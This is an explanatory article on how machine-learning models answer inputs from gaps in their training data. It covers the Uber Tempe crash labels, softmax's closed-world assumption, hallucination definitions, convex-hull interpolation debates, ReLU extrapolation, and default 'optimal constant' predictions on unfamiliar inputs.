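# Gaps in training data: how AI models answer unfamiliar inputs by interpolating and blending what they know

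## What a gap in training data is, and why a model answers anyway

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples instead of giving it written rules. The examples are finite, so they can't cover every input people might later give the model. A gap in the training data is a region of possible inputs for which there are few or no examples. Most models still return an answer there, based on what they learned from other inputs. The answer is sometimes right and sometimes a mixture of things that don't belong together.

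A well-documented case of software facing a scene that fit its categories badly comes from Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman, whom KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg. She was walking across a road away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle at her side. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. This is the sequence it produced:

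| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
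| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

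The crash had several causes, and the NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable one. It wrote about the software's design but little about its training data, so the case doesn't prove that a data gap killed anyone. Uber's cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The case does show that an object that fits no category well still gets a label, and that the rest of the system then acts on that label. Even the label "other" didn't help much, because the software assumed that an unknown object was stationary and ignored it unless it stood directly in the car's path, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

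### Distributions, samples and gaps

Researchers usually describe training data as a set of draws from a probability distribution. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) treats each training input as a draw from the training distribution, P_train(x), and its label as a draw from P(y|x), the probability of each label given that input. For a classifier of cats and dogs, P_train describes which breeds, poses and backgrounds appear in the photographs, and how often.

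The support of a distribution is the set of things it can produce with more than negligible probability. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) counts an input as outside the support only if the training density there is zero, while *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls an input "novel" if its probability under the training distribution is approximately zero. The looser definition suits photographs better because hardly any arrangement of pixels is strictly impossible. An input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

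A model is trained on a finite sample from a distribution, and the sample can miss things that the distribution contains. Suppose one photo in a million shows a certain rare dog breed. A random sample of 100,000 photos has about a 90% chance of including none of that breed, and a sample of a million still has a 37% chance. One missing breed hardly matters, but there may be 50,000 different things that are each this rare. Together they would make up 5% of all photos, so users would encounter one of them in about every twenty photos. These many kinds of input, each uncommon but together a sizeable share of the whole, are called the long tail.

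The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe gaps within the training set as "holes". If a set of cat and dog photos leaves out some breeds, those breeds are holes within the range the photos cover, while foxes, ducks and houses lie outside that range. Holes can be the harder problem, because a missing dog breed looks a lot like the breeds in the photos, so a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs will easily miss it.

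### Four kinds of difficult input

People often lump hard inputs together as "edge cases", but they are hard for different reasons.

Some gaps occur where the training data has only a few examples of something. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with 100 dogs and one cat. A classifier trained on it does fine on dogs but fails on many cats, and its probabilities are heavily skewed towards "dog".

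An ambiguous input fits two known categories about equally well. For example, a handwritten stroke with a slight bend at the top could be a 1 or a 7, and even a careful human reader may not be able to tell which. A model trained on thousands of examples of each digit may still be unable to tell.

A new combination is an arrangement of familiar parts that doesn't appear in the training examples. If a training set contains many people on foot and many people riding bicycles, but hardly anyone walking beside a bicycle, a scene like the one in Tempe is a new combination. Such a scene has a correct description, and a model might reach it by combining what it knows about the parts, or it might pick one part and ignore the other.

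Finally, an input may have no meaning, such as a grid of random pixels or a string of letters that spells nothing, so no label is correct for it. Whether an input has meaning depends on the task. A photograph of a shirt means something to a person, but no label is correct for it if the model's only task is to name the digit in a picture.

These categories overlap in practice because a rare digit shape can also be ambiguous. They are still worth distinguishing because the obvious remedy, collecting more data, affects them differently.

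### What more data can and can't fix

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and it shrinks with more training examples. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data, and more examples of the same sort don't reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. Some are hard to read because the writing is ambiguous, others only because the model hasn't learned to handle them.

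More training data helps with the lone cat because, as Valdenegro-Toro explains, a model trained on more cats gets more of them right and assigns them higher probabilities. But more data wouldn't help the model tell which digit this writer meant by the stroke between 1 and 7. A million more such strokes would teach it that about half of them were meant as 1s, if that is the true proportion, and the best possible answer would then be 50% for each digit.

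A model that has learned very little can give the same numbers. Valdenegro-Toro expects a model trained on only ten pictures, half cats and half dogs, to make many mistakes and give probabilities close to 0.5. So you can't tell from a 50–50 output alone whether the picture is ambiguous or the model has barely learned the task.

A new kind of information can resolve ambiguity that more data of the same kind cannot. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) shows two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement but separate cleanly when it has two. For the doubtful digit, the second measurement might be how the same person writes 7s elsewhere on the page. But each added measurement enlarges the space of possible inputs, so the model needs more examples to cover it, and model uncertainty rises as data uncertainty falls. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating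 both kinds of uncertainty together, likewise treats data uncertainty as irreducible unless someone reformulates the problem with extra features.

Extra measurements don't help when the question itself is ambiguous. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from missing information. An out-of-focus photo has lost information that a sharper one would contain, whereas a request to draw a picture for a caption has many acceptable answers. Nobody would want to remove this ambiguity, and it becomes a problem only if a model handles it badly, for example by averaging the acceptable answers into an unacceptable one.

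More data helps only partly with new combinations, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any data set. A thousand kinds of object make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, even without counting where the objects are or what they're doing. Collecting examples of them all is hopeless, so a model has to get most combinations right without having seen them. Meaningless inputs have no right label, so more examples can't reveal one. They can at most teach a model to recognize that no label applies, and only if it has some way to express that.

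### Why there is always an output

Many models have no such way. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a score for each label, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *Radial Prediction Layer* sets it out, with o_j for the score of label j, the formula is

p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i).

To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. If it gives a photo scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities sum to one whatever the photo shows. If all three scores are equal, each label gets a third, and a program that reports the top label will still name an animal, often the one that comes first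 in its list.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which would be useful here. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A photo of a bridge can come out as 67% dog even if it matches every animal poorly and dogs only slightly better than the rest.

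This design assumes that no classes exist beyond those on the list, which researchers call the closed-set or closed-world assumption. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, describes softmax as dividing the whole space of inputs among a fixed number of classes, although a finite set of examples leaves massive regions of that space unknown. The model therefore assigns even an input from an unknown region to one of the listed classes.

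Designers can loosen the constraint by adding an "other" label, as Uber did, by scoring each label separately so that all the scores can be low at once, or by rejecting any answer whose top probability falls below a threshold. Thresholds catch many unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and measured its uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. In about 97% of random pairings of a clothing picture with a digit, the clothing got the higher uncertainty. But the network classified some garments as digits with very little uncertainty, and its uncertainty was high for some badly formed digits, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

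### Models that write and draw

Models whose outputs are much richer than a label also have to produce an output for any input. Such a model represents each word, image or concept as an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training tends to give similar things similar lists, so one can picture embeddings as points in a space where "cat" lies nearer to "dog" than to "bridge". The model can also compute an embedding for random pixels or invented words. That embedding is a point in the same space, and the later layers process it like any other.

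A language model is a network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To generate text, a program uses the model's predicted probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, write this prediction as the same softmax formula, now over the model's whole vocabulary. The model produces probabilities for the next token whatever the input, even if it's a question about a person who doesn't exist.

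Unfamiliar input is normal for a language model. Sun and colleagues point out that the number of possible token sequences is astronomical and that most appear only once in the training set. A model can't memorize them all, either. Olmo-7B, an open model, has about 7 billion adjustable numbers, but its training text contained about 3 trillion tokens. A model must often rely on part of the input, a set of words it has seen before in other contexts, and its answer goes wrong when that part leaves out something important.

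Unlike the three-animal classifier, a language model can write "I don't know", but it will do so only if training has made those words a likely continuation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this by asking models questions about images without supplying any images. All of the frontier models in the test very often described the missing image and reasoned from their description.

An image generator learns to produce new pictures by training on existing ones, usually with captions. Diffusion models, a widely used type, start from random noise and remove it step by step, using a caption to guide each step, until a picture remains. A caption that matches nothing in the training data guides the process weakly or in odd directions, but the last step still produces a full grid of pixels.

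A model is commonly said to hallucinate when it produces a plausible output that is false, that the input doesn't support, or that couldn't occur under the real data distribution. Examples include a summary that reverses a company's results and a photorealistic hand with seven fingers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports hallucinations in text, image, video and audio models.

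*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document didn't support, even if it was true, and it later came to cover false statements about the world in general. The older and newer meanings can conflict. For example, a model might be given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If it is asked where he lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination judged against the passage but correct judged against the world. Liu and colleagues want test designers to specify which source of truth a test uses and which source takes precedence when two disagree. They count an output as a hallucination only if it contains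 a claim that is false by that standard. They label a claim that nobody can check "unknown", so their definition is narrower than the one above, which also includes unsupported claims.

Gaps in the data are one of several sources of hallucinations. A model can also repeat an error from its training text, or pick a wrong token by chance when the right one was nearly as probable. An answer inside a gap may still be good, depending largely on what the network computes for points between or beyond its training examples.

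## Interpolation and extrapolation: what a network computes between and beyond its examples

People often say that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, meaning that they handle inputs between their training examples and fail on inputs beyond them. The distinction is easy to picture when the input is a single number. If a network has learned prices from houses of 50 to 200 square metres, pricing a house of 120 is interpolation and pricing one of 400 is extrapolation. It's much less clear what "between" means for a photograph, which consists of thousands of numbers. Researchers also use "interpolation" to mean several different things.

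### Three meanings of interpolation

The geometric meaning relies on the convex hull of the training data. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points x_1 to x_N:

x = Σ_i λ_i x_i, where every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1.

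Predicting for a point in the hull is interpolation, and predicting for any other point is extrapolation. The hull can include regions with few or no examples. If the examples form a ring, the empty middle is still in the hull.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides points outside the hull into two kinds. Suppose all the training points lie on a straight line on a sheet of paper. A point on the line but beyond the training points counts as extrapolation, while a point off the line counts as "hyperpolation", because it differs from them in a direction in which they never varied.

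Whether an input lies between the training examples depends on how it is written down. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recounts an old experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number he gave it, using only even numbers as examples. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary every even number ends in 0, so an odd number changes a digit that was constant throughout training.

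Theorists also say that a model interpolates when it fits every training point exactly, with zero training error. This sense describes the model's fit to its training data, not the location of a new input. A curve through ten measured points interpolates in this sense even if you use it to predict far outside the range of the measurements.

An exact fit is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. Freeborn describes experiments in which the same kind of network fitted random labels perfectly and generalized well when the labels were real. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises around the size at which it first fits the training set exactly, and then falls again. This pattern, called "double descent", contradicts researchers' earlier expectation that a model large enough to memorize its data would do badly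 on new data.

Finally, interpolation can mean mixing two learned representations. If a and b are the embeddings of two inputs, (1 − t)a + tb moves from a to b as t goes from 0 to 1, through points that needn't correspond to any word. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) does this with pairs such as AND and NAND, recording a language model's predictions along the way.

### Why new points almost never fall inside the hull

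Much of the recent dispute concerns the geometric meaning of interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the convex hull of the training set. An image's dimensions are its pixel values, so even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

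If you draw 1,000 random numbers and then one more from the same source, the chance that the new number is the largest or smallest is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. If each example instead has 784 such numbers, independent of each other, the chance that a new example stays within the observed range on all of them is only about 21%. To be in the hull, it must also stay within the observed range along every diagonal direction, of which there are infinitely many.

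Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the probability that a new point is in the hull tends to 1 if the number of examples is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is below. This threshold is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10^27 at 200. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so these figures indicate only the scale, but no image collection comes close to either.

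Real photographs don't fill pixel space evenly. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lies on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, but this doesn't guarantee that new inputs will be interpolations. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, a curve that winds through many dimensions even though a single number is enough to locate any point on it. The number of examples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, because the hull consists of straight-line mixtures of the examples and a winding curve bends away from those.

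They then tested real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photos) and ImageNet (a million larger photos). They kept only a patch from the centre of each image and enlarged it step by step. As the patch grew, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially, becoming negligible long before the patch covered the whole image.

Nor did it help to use a network's own representation. ResNet18, an image network that had already learned from ImageNet, turns each picture into 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues picked some of those numbers at random and counted the test images that fell in the hull:

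| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, practically nothing would be left. Since image networks do well on test pictures anyway, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models are extrapolating and that there is nothing wrong with that. The geometry is hard to dispute, but it's less clear that people mean staying inside the hull when they say that networks only interpolate.

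### A reply from the last hidden layer

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of space. Suppose two neurons respond to the angle of a line, one most strongly at 30 degrees and the other at 60. As the angle sweeps from 30 to 60, the pair of responses traces an arc, so none of the intermediate pairs lies on the straight line joining the end pairs. Someone looking only at the neurons would call this extrapolation, even though only the angle is changing and it stays between 30 and 60 degrees.

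To look for such hidden quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the ten-category version of CIFAR) and examined the last hidden layer, the 128 neurons just before the output. He compressed their activity with an autoencoder, a second network that is trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons. He then fed the reconstructed activity back into the original classifier and checked whether the classifier still worked.

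Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to match the original accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That isn't true of the 128-neuron layer, so the two papers' factual findings are consistent.

This method may overstate how often points fall inside the hull, because squeezing data into fewer dimensions tends to push points into it whatever the data looks like. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is in the hull of the others, but eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all lost that information. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, because the compressed numbers must retain whatever the classifier needs, but he studied only small networks on two simple image collections.

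His other result, which may matter more, is that distance to the nearest training image predicted the network's errors better than hull membership did. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. He fitted a statistical model that used both factors to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. The network made more errors on images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and it usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to an example. The effect of hull membership was inconsistent across settings. Some measures of distance also failed for simple networks on CIFAR-10, but those networks classified poorly to begin with.

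### What remains of the word

Freeborn concludes that "both accounts are probably right": most predictions lie outside the hull in the full space but are close to interpolation on the curved surface. That seems fair for images, but the claim about the curved surface doesn't hold for every kind of data.

Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In one case the training data came from liquid water and the test data from 54 forms of ice. When they kept only the two directions in which the data varied most, every test point was inside the training data's hull. With roughly 10 to 20 directions, almost none were. In the two data sets where they checked, the models needed so many directions to reach their best accuracy that most test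 points lay outside the hull.

Closeness to the training data still helped predict error, though. Zeni and colleagues estimated how densely training points surrounded each test point, and errors in the predicted forces were lower where the density was higher. The exact relation varied with the material, the model and how they encoded the atoms.

Density also helps identify tests that only look like extrapolation, because a category that seems new to a chemist may lie in parts of the model's embedding space that the training data covers well. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) found that most of its supposedly out-of-distribution tests weren't hard for the models. In one test, 76% of the structures containing magnesium lay in well-covered parts of the space, and the model did much worse on the other 24%.

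For language models, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses distance instead of the hull. It measures how far a prompt is from the nearest one the training distribution can produce, for instance by counting the positions at which the two differ. It then examines how much all the models that give identical predictions on the training prompts could disagree at a given distance. At distance zero, which counts as interpolation, they can't disagree. As the distance grows, the training data allows more disagreement.

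The hull still has practical uses. When engineers have a program search for the best design according to a learned model, they need to keep the search away from designs where the model is untested. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes the hull as one way to do this, but notes, based on the argument by Balestriero and colleagues, that it may be too restrictive in high dimensions.

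So knowing that an input lies outside the hull of high-dimensional training data barely helps predict whether the model will be right. It is more useful to know how many similar examples the model was trained on, with similarity measured in its own representation. With only one or two input variables, the old meaning of "extrapolation" works fine, and we can see exactly what a network computes.

### Straight pieces between the examples

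A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces a negative total z with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. With a single input x, the neuron's output is flat on one side of a point, called the breakpoint, and a straight slope on the other. A network with one layer of such neurons scales their outputs and adds them up, so its output is a chain of straight pieces that can bend only at the neurons' breakpoints.

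Four neurons are enough for a rough version of x²:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3).

From x = 0 to x = 1, only the first neuron is active, and the output rises with slope 1. The second neuron switches on at x = 1, which raises the slope to 3. The slope then increases to 5 at x = 2 and to 7 at x = 3. The output is exactly right at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where it equals 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Between these points it is slightly too high. At x = 1.5, for example, it is 2.5 instead of 2.25.

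The size of that error follows from a little algebra, which Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, work through. The straight line that meets x² at two points a and b is L(x) = (a + b)x − ab, and it misses by

L(x) − x² = (x − a)(b − x).

The error is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them. If h is the distance from a to b, the largest error is h²/4, which for h = 1 gives the 0.25 above.

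A straight piece that matches a smooth function f at both ends has an error of at most max|f''|h²/8, where h is the distance between neighbouring breakpoints and f'' is the second derivative, which measures how sharply f curves. For x², f'' is always 2. Halving h cuts this bound to a quarter. Shifting each piece by half of its largest error lowers the bound to max|f''|h²/16, and no straight piece can do better on x². Some error remains as long as the function curves.

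With more than one input, the breakpoints become creases that divide the input space into flat-sided regions, and the network applies one linear formula within each region. The number of regions needed for a given accuracy rises steeply with the number of inputs. Rocha and colleagues put it on the order of ε^(−d/2) for an error of ε with d inputs. Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes about 10 regions with one input and 10 billion with ten.

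Trained networks don't reach even these limits. Rocha and colleagues gave a network with 12 hidden neurons the angle of a point on a circle of radius 1 and trained it to output the point. Its outputs formed a polygon with 12 corners, which were not necessarily on the circle, and the radius was off by as much as 0.08. A regular 12-sided polygon with its corners on the circle would be off by only 0.034. They also trained 24 networks of eight different widths on x². Each network's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest possible for the number of pieces it used.

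Another of their experiments shows that more examples do help. They kept the network at 12 hidden neurons and trained it on x² between −3 and 3 with 5, 10, 25 and then 150 evenly spaced examples. The error fell about eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052. The network gained hardly any new pieces, using 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints, so most of the improvement came from putting the breakpoints in better places.

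In a gap inside the data, few examples determine where training places the bends, so a long straight piece may cross a region where the true function curves. The network can then fit every example exactly and still be wrong between them.

### Straight lines beyond the examples

Beyond x = 4, the four-neuron network has no more breakpoints, so it continues along the line y = 7x − 12, which passes through its last two exact points, (3, 9) and (4, 16). At x = 10 it predicts 58, while x² is 100. At x = 100 it predicts 688, while x² is 10,000. The formula for the error between the points also works beyond them. At x = 10, it gives (10 − 3)(4 − 10) = −42.

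I built that network by hand, but trained ones do much the same.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions. They then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

Any ReLU network with finitely many neurons eventually becomes linear. Xu and colleagues proved the stronger result that a ReLU network approaches a straight line at a known rate, with the deviation in slope shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network that starts from random weights and is trained with squared error in infinitely small steps. Their experiments showed the same pattern in ordinary networks of different depths and widths.

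Continuing in a straight line is correct when the true function is straight. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealized setting, a network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values, the errors outside the training data were much larger. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

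The absolute value |x| also works, since it consists of two straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues, who base a general criterion for correct generalization on such cases, report that a ReLU network extrapolates |x| almost without error if the training range includes the corner at zero. The data has to include every bend, however, so a network that has seen three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't produce the other forty-seven.

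Other neuron functions lead to different continuations. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3, where the largest true value is 9. A network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is common in transformers, the design behind most language models. A single GELU neuron flattens on one side, but fitting x² generally takes neurons facing both ways, so the GELU network kept growing in both directions. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000.

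Many modern networks also contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one normalization step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the data. Without normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow indefinitely. In small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with one normalization step soon levelled off. Normalization therefore makes extreme outputs less likely, which matters for something like a robot arm, but the outputs can still be wrong. If the true function is x², for example, a prediction that levels off ends up further from the correct value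 than one that keeps rising.

These results concern inputs whose numerical values grow large. A language model reads "10,000" in a prompt as tokens rather than as a large input value, so the theorems don't directly describe its answer. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model received two points from a bell-shaped curve, both with inputs between −5 and 5, and had to predict values at much larger inputs. In all three examples it predicted values close to zero, which is correct for a bell curve, whereas extending a line through the two points would generally give different values.

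### High confidence far from the data

Straight-line continuation can make a classifier almost certain of its answer on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU classifier's probability for one of its labels approaches 100%.

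In the proof, a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions. A ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, so far enough out, the ray stays in a single region. There, each label's score changes linearly with the scaling factor α. The label whose score has the largest slope eventually scores highest, and its lead keeps growing.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the leading label's probability approaches 100% as its lead grows. Suppose that two labels have scores of 2α and 1.9α. When α rises from 10 to 100, the gap grows from 1 to 10 and the first label's probability rises from 73% to 99.995%, even though the input has not become more typical of that label.

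The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that no two labels have exactly the same slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. The second is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly cover valid images.

Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks in practice, multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photos. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks remained more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. On noise that they had not scaled up, average confidence was lower but still far too high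 for images that show nothing, ranging from 46% for the MNIST network to 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 one.

A radial basis function network avoids the problem. Each of its scores is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so each of K labels gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this. Both kinds of network end in the same softmax, so the false certainty comes from ReLU scores, which keep growing with distance.

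Unfamiliar inputs in ordinary use are rarely scaled-up noise, and the theorem does not apply to the many networks that include normalization. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that on realistic unfamiliar images, the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant instead.

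## Default answers to unfamiliar inputs

Many networks drift towards a constant answer, which is often the best one possible without looking at the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues documented this drift in image and text classifiers in 2023 and called this answer the "optimal constant solution". A year later, Kang and another group found a similar default in language models, where it comes from a small part of the training data.

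### The best answer without the input

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. The optimal constant solution is the one output f that gives the lowest average loss if the network has to return it for every input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i).

Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss. The inputs don't appear in the formula at all.

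Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which charges −ln p when the network gave probability p to the correct label. Take a training set of 70% dogs, 20% cats and 10% foxes. Answering with exactly those probabilities every time costs 0.80 per photo on average. Answering one third for each animal costs 1.10. Answering 98% dog and 1% for each of the others costs 1.40, because every cat or fox is then very expensive. In general, if p_i are the true frequencies, answering with other probabilities q_i adds a cost of

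Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

which is zero only when q matches p. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Other losses have other defaults. With squared error, the best constant answer is the average of the training labels. A network can also predict the mean and spread of a bell curve, and be scored on how probable that curve makes the correct number. The best constant answer is then the mean and spread of all the training labels. So a network that estimates ages from faces might fall back on "33" under squared error, with no sign that this is a default, but on "33, give or take 20" under the bell-curve loss.

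### Stranger inputs, more similar answers

Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data in various ways:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | The same kinds of photo with noise and other corruptions |
| ImageNet photos | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product photos of household items | Ordinary photos, clip art and art |
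| Animals | Other subtypes of the same animal classes |
| Objects | Other subtypes of the same object classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |

The image networks were ResNets and VGGs, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Depending on the task, the networks learned to classify inputs using cross-entropy loss, to predict a bell curve, or to predict each possible answer's reward using squared error.

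To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a second, simpler classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. Their OOD score is the average probability this classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it couldn't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They then used KL divergence or squared distance to measure how far the main network's predictions were from the optimal constant.

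The higher the OOD score, the closer the predictions came to the constant. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of unfamiliar data. In a simpler demonstration, the researchers rotated handwritten sixes and added noise to pictures of cars, and the average prediction moved towards the constant as they increased the distortion. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so its constant is 10% for each, and moving towards it looks the same as losing confidence. But the bell-curve networks' predicted spread grew, which is evidence against the explanation that a network's outputs simply shrink on strange inputs.

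The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have produced part of the drift. The OOD score measures only how distinguishable two sets are, so a test set made up entirely of one familiar kind of photo, such as brown dogs on grass, would score high even though the network classifies such photos well.

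### Weak signals and fixed biases

For every input, a neuron adds the same offset, called its bias, to the weighted inputs. If the weighted inputs are small, the bias largely determines the result.

Suppose the last layer of the animal classifier has biases of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for dog, cat and fox, which are the natural logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A clear photo of a cat adds 5 to the cat score and nothing to the others, and softmax gives 97% cat. A strange drawing of a cat adds only 1, which is not enough to outweigh the fact that most training photos showed dogs, and the result is about 52% dog, 40% cat and 7% fox. If the drawing adds nothing, only the biases are left and the output is 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% fox.

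Kang, Setlur and colleagues found much the same thing inside trained networks. A layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of activity, and training inputs tend to produce those patterns. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity that overlaps less with them, so multiplying it by the weights gives smaller numbers, and the effect grows from layer to layer. The researchers then calculated what a network would output if the signal reaching one of its last layers were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant. The same trends appeared in ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalization.

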